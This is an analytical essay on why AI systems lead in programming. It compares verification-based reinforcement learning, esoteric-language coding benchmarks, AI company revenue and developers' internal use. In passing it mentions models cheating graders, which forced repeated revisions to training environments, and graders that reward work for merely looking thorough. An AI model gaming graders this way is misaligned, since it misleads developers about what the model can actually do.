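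Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way past the limit, at least on mathematics. They identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, had a stronger model write worked solutions to 20 of them, and trained the weaker model on those solutions before starting RLVR. They repeated this three times. On average, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Practice can therefore extend what a model can do, but here the model needed a few examples first. I take this as support for both explanations, because 20 examples at a time is very little data, but without them the verifier had little or nothing to reward.

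#### Training with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it showed after training.

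Part of the explanation is a habit from pretraining. Before the extra training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run it. Shao and colleagues found that these answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code. But this can't explain the whole gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, only 11.5 points above its starting score of 49.4%, so about ten points must have come from something else.

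In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits because training limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% relative change. A token with a probability of 1% hits the limit at 1.2%, but a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Decreases are limited for both tokens. Over many random updates, the model therefore drifts towards what it was already likely to do.

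Other researchers doubt that the gains are as large as they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers of this kind often use weak baselines, and that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), changes in prompt formatting can substantially shift the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models. These models may also have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. On the 2025 AIME contest, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

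Random rewards also usually failed with models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo. An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) comes closest to isolating the reason. Researchers trained two versions of the same OLMo model, one from before a late stage of its general training and one from after, on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. The results differed, so the cause must have been something the models had learned earlier.

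Gupta and Joshi list three rival explanations for the random-reward results (the update limit, exposure to test problems, and the strength of the original model) and consider the question open. They also describe an experiment that shows why the verifier still matters. A general-purpose Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the verifier's verdicts reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. It learned nothing when the verdicts were reversed for half the questions, because they then carried no information. A verifier can be quite inaccurate and still useful, at least for a model with the right background, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

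### The same problems in rare languages

Comparing programming languages tests more directly how much data matters. A computer can check a sorting program by comparing its output with the right answer, whatever language the program is in. If easy verification were enough, models should be about equally good at all languages.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In four rare languages, the best scores ranged from about 1% to 11%, and in a fifth no model solved any. The models received the documentation for each language, but in the rare ones they solved only problems from the easiest quarter. The best models did equally well in Python and JavaScript even though JavaScript has nearly five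 times Python's share of The Stack v2, so once a language has plenty of code, having more makes no visible difference on problems this simple.

All five languages began as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a two-dimensional grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code. Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. Sharma and Chopra counted GitHub repositories by topic and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

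Allowing OpenAI's GPT-5.4 eight attempts per problem raised the share of Befunge-98 problems it solved only from 5.0% to 8.8%. Including three worked examples in the prompt added an average of 0.8 points across the models and languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, most of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run, which suggests it had not learned the basic rules of those languages.

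An earlier test gave tentative evidence that reinforcement learning might help. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked models to write simple Brainfuck programs. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, solved 95% of tasks that involved copying a short text, while GPT-4o solved none. But o1 solved only 1% of tasks that involved sorting five items, and the two models may differ in other ways.

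#### What happened when models could practise

The results were very different when models worked as agents. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. Each agent had a workspace where it could save files and run programs any number of times. It could submit up to three solutions to each problem, and saw only how many hidden tests each one passed. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

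On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, both agents did this largely by avoiding the unfamiliar language and writing Python programs that generated the code. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, and this passed every test. In Python, an agent can name a memory cell and reuse working code, instead of keeping track of where everything is in a long string of symbols.

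When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27. Combining the two studies roughly shows how much each kind of help contributed to GPT-5.4's score.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Give one answer, without running it | 2 |
| Revise its answer up to five times after seeing the output | 5 |
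| Run programs freely in a workspace, but write all Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Run programs freely and generate Brainfuck from Python | 79 |

The studies used different software and rules, so small differences mean little. But the model's training and the supply of public Brainfuck code were the same throughout. Much of the improvement came from letting the model run and save programs, and even more came from letting it use Python. With JavaScript instead of Python, GPT-5.4 did almost as well, solving 77 problems. Its success therefore depended on being able to check its work easily and on knowing some popular language very well.

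Weaker agents gained much less from the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 4 Brainfuck problems, and letting it run more programs hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12, and still solved 12 when the researchers gave it a written description of the successful strategy. When they gave it reusable Python code for generating Brainfuck, without any solutions to the test problems, it solved 64. So a small amount of the right code can help a model more than unlimited chances to check its programs.

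### Training on languages with little code

The agents in these experiments used a verifier only while they worked. *Agnostics* tests whether training with a verifier can make up for missing data. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues chose five low-resource languages that people use for real work. They rewrote programming problems so that every program reads text and prints an answer, which let one verifier check all five languages. Adding a language required a short configuration file and, for OCaml and Fortran, took about an hour.

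They trained one copy of Qwen 3 4B for each language. The table shows the percentage of a separate set of contest problems that each copy solved on its first attempt, and includes a model eight times as large for comparison.

| Language | Share of The Stack v2 | Before training | After training | Qwen 3 32B, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 0.53% | 11 | 23 | 22 |
| R | 0.35% | 10 | 15 | 17 |
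| Julia | 0.10% | 10 | 22 | 26 |
| Fortran | 0.07% | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| OCaml | not listed | 1 | 7 | 2 |

In Lua, practice with a verifier helped about as much as making the model eight times larger. In Fortran it helped far more, and the small model beat Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 6. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues assume that Qwen had already trained on all the public code in these languages. If so, practice with the verifier produced improvements that training on that code had not.

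They also tried supplying more data instead, training the small model on nearly 2,000 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, but this raised its score to only 3. Yue and colleagues had found that learning from a stronger model extends what a model can do, but the teacher has to be good at the task, and Claude Sonnet 4 itself scored just 12 in Fortran with extended thinking.

The Fortran result is hard to describe as merely drawing out an existing ability. During training, the model wrote 11,400 correct programs, compared with 158 from the original model in the same number of attempts. A person who needs a Fortran program would reasonably say that the original model couldn't write one, though someone who agrees with Yue and colleagues could reply, perhaps correctly, that it might have found the same solutions given thousands of attempts at each problem.

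Still, the verifier only partly made up for the model's weakness in these languages. The scores remained low, and gains on easier problems were smaller. On a benchmark of short functions, the model went from 61% to 64% in Lua, from 51% to 54% in Julia, and from 36% to 43% in R.

### What else differs between languages

The comparison between Python and the joke languages exaggerates the effect of data, because those languages are difficult on purpose. Even an experienced programmer who had memorised all eight Brainfuck commands would find it painful to sort a list with them. The agents' success with Python generators suggests that much of the trouble came from the bookkeeping these languages require. The Whitespace results also suggest this, since GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the problems to solving all of them once it had a workspace.

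The scores also don't closely follow the amount of public code. Models did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. They did worst in Whitespace, which has 125. Among ordinary languages, Qwen 3 4B did as well in Julia as in R before training, even though R has a larger share of The Stack v2. How awkward a language is must matter too.

Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, because AI has solved very hard problems in mathematics. I don't find this convincing, because being good at difficult proofs doesn't make it easy to keep track of memory cells in Brainfuck. They do acknowledge that proving data scarcity is the cause would require a controlled experiment with an invented language. To keep the difficulty of the language fixed, researchers could give otherwise identical models different amounts of code in that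 language, then compare how well they write it.

Popular languages have more public code, but they also have more paying users and more material for later training. No company makes money from Shakespeare programs, so AI developers have little reason to build training environments for them. The same applies, less strongly, to Fortran and OCaml. Even if the verifier works equally well in every language, companies use it more in some than in others. Some of the gap between languages may therefore come from a lack of practice rather than a lack of data, and *Agnostics* shows that practice can help.

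### When a verifier can replace data

A verifier can replace data in a particular language when the model already knows how to do the task in another. After training in OCaml, the share of the model's programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, though this may be because the earlier programs were too broken to judge their logic. The model mostly learned how to write solutions in OCaml. It had probably learned how to solve the problems from the much larger supply of code and explanations in other languages. Formal proof, which has little data of its own, may benefit from ordinary written mathematics in the same way.

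When a model succeeds too rarely to start learning from practice, a little outside help may be enough. For Fortran and OCaml, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues showed a larger model some of Qwen's faulty programs and asked it for 10 to 20 sentences of advice, which they added to the training prompts. They left the advice out of the final test, so Qwen had to rely on what it had learned. The 20 worked solutions in Cai and colleagues' experiment played a similar role. In both cases, though, the help came from a model that had learned from a great deal of public text.

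In Go, a verifier replaced human data entirely. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and surpassed an earlier system that had started from human games. Every game has a winner, however badly both sides play, so AlphaZero could learn from its very first game. Random text, by contrast, is almost never a working program, so tests would give an untrained model almost nothing to learn from. Han and colleagues would like to train models to reason by reinforcement learning from the start, but they consider this infeasible in ordinary language, where choosing each token from about 40,000 possibilities gives roughly 10^46 sequences of just ten tokens. They suggest starting with artificial tasks that use far fewer tokens. Until something like that works, tests can only improve a model that has already learned a good deal about programming from people.

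## The case that revenue explains the lead

Even with public code and software tests available, training a model to program takes money. A company has to hire engineers to build the tasks, buy computing time for millions of attempts, and assign researchers who could be working on something else. According to the revenue explanation, AI companies have invested more in programming than in other skills because programmers and their employers pay well for AI that can code.

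A set of training tasks costs the same to build however many customers later use the model. Suppose a company wants 10,000 new tasks, and each costs $2,000 to write and $2,400 in computing time to train on, for a total of $44 million. If the training raises sales by 1%, it adds $140 million a year for a product with $14 billion in annual sales, but only $500,000 for one with $50 million. The company would buy the tasks for the first product but not the second, even if the work were equally easy to check for both.

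### What AI companies buy

Those prices are realistic. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI about the market for training environments, including people at the startups that build them and the AI companies that buy them. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that rare, complicated software tasks cost $20,000. The $2,400 figure for computing time is an estimate by Mechanize, one of the startups.

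Many tasks also need a simulated environment. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2025 at $1.16 billion. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion at Mechanize's rate. Anthropic may not have spent the money it discussed, but the sum suggests how far ahead of its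 sales the company was willing to invest.

In January 2026, coding environments were most in demand. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers were acquiring failed startups for their private code, which engineers can turn into new tasks. They describe Anthropic as focused on code and often the first customer of new environment companies. OpenAI spent more in total but spread the money over more kinds of work.

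Coding tasks can also be unusually cheap, which gives companies a reason to buy them beyond customer demand. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and automatically filtered them down to 21,336 usable tasks. Buying that many at the interviewees' prices would cost between $4 million and $43 million. A company choosing between programming and a field like insurance claims would therefore get more training tasks for its money in programming, even if customers paid the same for both.

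One founder told Barber and Denain that office workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, were about to "explode" as a source of training tasks because AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". These workflows were already a major growth area, alongside coding. Mathematics is easier to check than either, but one interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. That fits the revenue explanation, although another interviewee gave the technical reason that skills from mathematics tasks carry over less well to other work. AI's progress in mathematics has kept up with its progress in programming even though mathematics brings in little revenue, so fast progress doesn't require large sales.

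The effect of extra spending is also limited. Interviewees said the hardest part of expanding was maintaining quality. Experts were fairly easy to find but hard to supervise, and building a grader that models couldn't cheat took many rounds of revision. A company that doubled its budget for legal tasks might get twice as many tasks without getting twice as much useful training.

### How much of the revenue comes from coding

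Most public figures on AI revenue are run rates, which project a recent period's sales, often a month's, over a year. In a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than the revenue of the past twelve months. Run rates can also be unreliable. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's run rate was nearly $70 billion. Six weeks later, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) gave a revised figure of about $50 billion, which was lower partly because of a difference in accounting.

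Anthropic's revenue depended heavily on programmers from early on. In early 2025, 80% of it came from developers and companies that built Anthropic's models into their own products, according to Sacra's *Claude Code vs. Cursor*. Many of those products were coding tools. That August, VentureBeat reported that two of them, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion run rate. Together with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, they accounted for roughly a third of the total.

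Claude Code then grew faster than the rest of the company:

| Date | Claude Code run rate | Anthropic run rate | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $0.4 billion | $5 billion | 8% |
| End of 2025 | $1.1 billion | $9 billion | 12% |
| February 2026 | $2.5 billion | $14 billion | 18% |
| Around the start of April 2026 | $6 billion | $30 billion | 20% |
| June to July 2026 | $14 billion | $65 billion | 22% |

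The July 2025 row is Asplund's estimate in *Anthropic's ChatGPT*. Ben's Bites cites WIRED for the 12% share at the end of 2025. The February figures come from Anthropic, as reported by VerityNews and by Constellation Research in *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. The two later rows combine the company total that Claw Times takes from The Atlantic with figures from Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), and the dates of the total and the Huxiu figures don't match exactly.

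Between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026, Claude Code added about $13 billion to Anthropic's run rate, which rose by $56 billion in total. That is less than a quarter of the growth, so the table doesn't support Claw Times's claim that Claude Code alone explains Anthropic's acceleration. According to Huxiu, Anthropic earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models. Much of that access surely goes into other companies' coding tools, so the true share for coding is higher than 22%, but these figures can't show whether it is more than half. Anthropic also relies less on its largest customers than it used to. Customers outside the top five brought in 79% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, whereas a year earlier two customers had accounted for about 30% of it.

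Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Mills puts it at nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025. Tully's figures imply about $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone and $11.6 billion for the second. Mowshowitz (2026) reports $16.8 billion for the third quarter in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Coding was a much smaller business for OpenAI until recently. In early 2025, the company earned 73% of its revenue from ChatGPT. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates that Codex had a run rate of $1 billion in January 2026. That was about 5% of OpenAI's total, which was then around $20 billion according to *OpenAI удвоила темп выручки за 2026 год и превысила $40 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's roughly $10 billion in revenue. Blake attributes part of this growth to coding agents, but also credits ChatGPT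 Work, which is for general office tasks.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI gives a rough test of the revenue explanation. If companies improve their models most where their customers pay, Anthropic should have been stronger at coding, because it had more coding customers. Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025 and put Anthropic's share of spending on AI for coding at 54%, compared with 40% of business spending on language models overall, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source. But OpenAI's models were also strong at programming while most of its money came from people chatting with ChatGPT. Revenue may help explain why one company was ahead of the other, but it is a weaker explanation for why both had a lead in programming.

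### Did the money come before the ability?

Sales of AI coding tools could be high because companies invested in them, or because the tools worked. If good tools cause high sales, comparing revenue across fields will overstate how much revenue matters. Economists call this reverse causation. One way to look for it is to put events in chronological order.

| Date | What models could do | What customers paid |
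|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model, writes simple programs | No major coding product yet |
| Mid-2021 | A version trained on code solves 28.8% of a set of short Python problems | GitHub offers a free preview of Copilot, which suggests code as people type |
| June 2022 | Copilot completes lines and short functions | GitHub starts charging $10 a month |
| 2024 to early 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes the default model in Cursor | Cursor reaches a $100 million run rate within 12 months |
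| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, which edits and tests whole projects | Claude Code reaches $400 million by July |
| November 2025 | Anthropic releases improved agents | Claude Code reaches $1 billion, then $14 billion by June 2026 |

The 2021 result comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained the model after noticing that GPT-3 could write simple programs without being trained specifically to do so. METR's trend for software tasks begins in 2019, three years before GitHub charged anyone for Copilot, so sales of coding tools can't have paid for that early progress.

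Later sales also followed ability, often within months, as customers seemed to switch to whichever tool worked best. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved to Claude Code in large numbers between the end of 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of Copilot and Cursor. Anthropic had just released its improved agents. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's growth slowed to 45%, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to its models becoming less impressive relative to rivals. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the same quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

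This order of events is consistent with the revenue explanation, because companies invest on the basis of sales they expect. Anthropic was discussing its $1 billion budget before the jump in sales. It could finance that budget with money from investors, who put in $3.5 billion in March 2025, about three times the company's revenue for the first half of that year. Companies can also judge demand from a rival's sales. By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, it could see from Anthropic's coding sales how much customers would pay. Asplund describes GPT-5 as trained specifically for coding and priced well below Anthropic's models.

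Most plausibly, models first became fairly good at programming with little help from customers, which made coding tools worth selling. The sales, and the prospect of more, then probably attracted investment that improved the models and, in turn, sales. Revenue is a better explanation for the acceleration since 2024 than for the early lead, but training with automatic checks (RLVR) spread in the same period, so the timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

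### How economists isolate demand

Drug companies pose the same problem for economists, since an effective drug creates its own sales. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn got around it by estimating the size of each drug market from people's ages instead of from sales. In simplified form, the potential market for a category of drugs is:

M = Σ (sₐ × Yₐ)

Here sₐ is the share of income that age group a spends on the category, Yₐ is the group's total income, and the sum runs over all age groups. Acemoglu and Linn held the spending shares fixed, so M changed only when the number of people in a group or their incomes changed. As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew, and the market for young people's drugs shrank. Heart drugs that appeared in the 1990s did not affect birth rates in the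 1950s, so reverse causation is not a serious worry.

They compared these changes with the number of new drugs that entered the American market between 1970 and 2000. They accounted for lasting differences between categories and for trends that affected all drugs. A 1% increase in a category's potential market led to about 4% to 6% more new drugs in that category, including generic copies.

Pierre Dubois and colleagues found a much weaker effect in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015). Using newer data, they estimated that a 1% increase in expected market size raises the number of new drugs by about 0.23%. For a market that grows by 10%, the first study implies roughly 46% to 77% more new drugs, and the second implies about 2%. Both support the idea that demand directs research, but their estimates of the effect differ by a factor of around twenty.

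Demand also isn't enough when results take a long time to arrive. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied this in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), using several decades of cancer trial records. To show that a drug extends life, researchers have to follow patients until enough of them have died. This took about a year of follow-up per patient in one trial for prostate cancer that had spread, and about nine years in another for prostate cancer that had not.

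Across cancers and stages of disease, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer trials. Budish and colleagues found that the pattern disappeared for blood cancers, where regulators accept quicker measures, such as blood counts, as evidence that a drug works. This suggests that companies weren't simply responding to a greater need for drugs against deadlier cancers. The shortage of slow trials was also worse among those that companies paid for than among publicly funded ones. The researchers estimated that patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

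#### What carries over to AI

The cancer study supports the founder's remark about valuable and quantifiable work. Patients with early cancers were a large market, but companies neglected them because the results took so long. A blood count could give those trials a quicker result, roughly as a software test does for a coding task. Part of the reason for the neglect was that drug companies usually file patents before trials begin, so a long trial uses up the years in which they can sell without competition. That part doesn't apply to AI companies, which depend less on patents, but they replace their models every few months. If it takes two years to find out whether a business plan worked, the result will arrive several models too late.

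The ageing study is harder to apply. No population change has suddenly increased demand for programming but not for other fields. The nearest equivalent might be what employers paid for each kind of work before AI could do any of it, since AI's later success can't have affected those wages. Programming is valuable by that measure, but it doesn't stand out. Managers and nurses are also well paid, and AI is not known for leading in either kind of work. A defender of the revenue explanation can answer that companies care about the part of the work a model could plausibly take over, which excludes physical tasks such as changing a bandage. That is reasonable, but deciding which work a model could plausibly take over requires considering data and verification again.

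The drug study differs from the AI case in two other ways. Acemoglu and Linn counted new drugs, whereas the question about AI is how much models improve, and a larger market might lead to many similar coding tools without improving the underlying models much. Training a model to write code may also make it better at spreadsheets, whereas a heart drug rarely helps with asthma. Spending on coding could therefore speed up progress in fields that have hardly any customers of their own.

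### What the revenue explanation predicts

If revenue is the main cause, AI progress in a field should speed up once buyers appear, even if companies first have to build ways to check the work. Office work is an early test. Anthropic previewed Cowork, its agent for office tasks, in January 2026, as the market for office training tasks was growing. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers adopted Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage. AI agents' scores on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index have also risen steeply.

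The revenue explanation predicts this, but the buyers aren't yet paying much. Rijo also reports that people who use Anthropic's business service for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average. If revenue is driving the improvement, it must mostly be revenue the companies hope to earn. Spillover from coding could produce the same rise without any revenue from office customers.

A better test would be a field where demand jumps for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a government might require every large building to have a detailed safety plan, and thousands of owners would need help writing one. No machine can reliably tell a good plan from a bad one today. If revenue explains the lead, AI companies should pay engineers and fire-safety experts to build training tasks and graders, and models should soon improve faster at writing these plans than at writing similar documents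 that nobody is buying. If cheap verification matters more, the companies could spend the same money and end up with graders that reward plans for merely looking thorough.

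## The case that AI developers' own use of code explains the lead

Hundreds of people at an AI company write code every day, while few ever write something like a fire-safety plan. According to the own-use explanation, this makes AI companies both better at improving models' programming and more eager to do so. The explanation would apply even to a company that sold no coding product, because it would still need software to build its models. It could therefore explain why OpenAI's models were strong at programming while most of its money came from people chatting with ChatGPT, a fact that revenue explains poorly.

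AI developers' use of their own models for programming could make those models better at coding in three ways. Staff notice a model's programming failures immediately and can tell good code from bad. They can also write training tasks without hiring outside experts. Finally, a better coding model speeds up the company's research, which gives its leaders a reason to choose programming over another field that would bring in just as much money.

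### Employees as the first users

Claude Code started as an internal tool that Anthropic employee Boris Cherny built as a side project. According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), engineers took it up so eagerly that chief executive Dario Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing them to use it. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that around the start of 2025 he decided coding models had become good enough to speed up an AI company's own research, and encouraged staff to experiment with them. When the tool spread quickly inside the company, Anthropic decided to sell it.

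Amodei told Patel that engineers who use Claude Code every day give its developers fast feedback, and that some of their complaints shape the next model. He thinks this is why Anthropic launched a coding model and not a pharmaceutical company. Amodei trained in biology, but Anthropic had none of the resources that drug development needs. The example also reflects slow verification, since even a company full of biologists would have to wait for drug trials.

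Users can also catch faults that tests miss, such as code so tangled that the next engineer has to rewrite it. In a mid-2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Amodei said that many models seem good at coding but not in the way that matters to their users, and that a company with no direct users may not know where its model needs to improve. But those users don't have to be employees. Amodei told Patel that internal feedback mattered more in the early days, before millions of other people used Claude Code.

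Programmers who can spot a wrong answer immediately may still misjudge whether a tool saves them time. Patel cited a METR study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Anthropic (2025), which reports a survey of the company's own staff, acknowledges that the METR study is a reason for caution about what employees say.

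### Writing training tasks in-house

By early 2026, AI companies were building more of their own training tasks. Barber and Denain list several reasons, including staff's direct expertise in fields such as AI research. The companies also wanted to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins and to keep their training plans secret.

If a coding agent spoils an experiment by feeding the same data to a model twice, the engineer who finds the mistake already has the faulty program, knows how to repair it and can write a test for the repair. Turning the mistake into a training task might take an afternoon. To make a similar task about insurance claims, the engineer's company would have to find a claims expert, explain what a training task is, and then check work that none of its engineers could judge.

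This advantage is real but probably not decisive. The founder of one company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that finding experts wasn't very hard. A researcher they interviewed said a very heavy user of Claude Code might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do. Coding tasks were also what AI companies most wanted from outside suppliers in January 2026. If staff expertise were the main advantage, companies should mostly have bought tasks in fields their staff didn't know. Perhaps they wanted more coding tasks than their engineers had time to write, but then the extra tasks depended on money.

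### Speeding up the company's own research

OpenAI has said publicly that it wants AI to do AI research. On 28 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal "by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026. The Information describes automated research as a long-held ambition at companies like OpenAI. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that removing the obstacles to AI that speeds up its own development was one of the biggest priorities at Anthropic.

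A better coding model could save its developer a lot of money even if it had no customers. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. If the model let researchers get 1% more out of that computing power, the gain would be worth about $190 million a year, more than four times the $44 million that 10,000 new training tasks cost in the earlier example. A model trained on insurance claims would bring no such saving, even if it sold just as well.

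However, faster coding helps only with the parts of research that are limited by people's time. Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Researchers gave much higher figures for their own output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, described in the company's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate was about four times what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

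Both estimates could be roughly right. Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original total time taken by the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose that staff work takes up a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes up the rest. If AI makes the staff four times faster, development becomes 1.18 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, development would be only 1.25 times as fast. The one-fifth share is an assumption, but any such limit gives companies a reason to want AI that chooses better experiments as well as AI that writes code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic considered its research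 significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

Faster research should also produce models that are better at law or medicine, so it explains coding's lead only if company leaders put more effort into coding because of it. The reasons they give are mixed. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to develop strong coding first in the context of its focus on business customers. Amodei told Collison that coding had grown fastest mainly because programmers are "socially and technically adjacent" to AI developers and quick to try new tools, which would explain a lead in adoption rather than ability. He also said that Anthropic probably works on science and medicine more than their immediate profits justify, because it considers them worthwhile. A company may therefore invest more in a field than sales would justify for reasons other than its own use.

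### How much the companies rely on their own models

AI now writes most of the new code at some of these companies. At Google, the share rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code's preview in February 2025. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for a total of 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

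These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much it helps. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that sounds closer to research progress, but that figure depends on what counts as leading.

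Like revenue, heavy internal use came too late to explain the early lead. Anthropic's engineers hardly used Claude to write code until 2025, when it was already good at coding. Developers' own experience with code may still have helped earlier, since OpenAI's researchers wrote code themselves and were well placed to see the potential in GPT-3's first simple programs. Internal use has probably contributed more since 2025, but revenue and training with automatic checks (RLVR) were growing at the same time.

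Patel also asked why the company with the best coding model hadn't pulled away from the others, if using it made research so much faster. Instead, the leading companies kept overtaking one another. Amodei replied that a 5% speed-up had been too small to matter and that the advantage was only beginning to grow. He added that Anthropic couldn't entirely stop competitors from using its models.

### Are models better at the companies' own work?

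If developers' own use were the main cause, models should do especially well at the work that AI companies' staff do every day. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks they do worse there than on standard tests. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he estimated that models' time horizon was 2 or 3 times shorter on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's suite. He gave this estimate in passing, without a method. OpenAI's October figures suggest a larger gap, perhaps fifteenfold, but they include only tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

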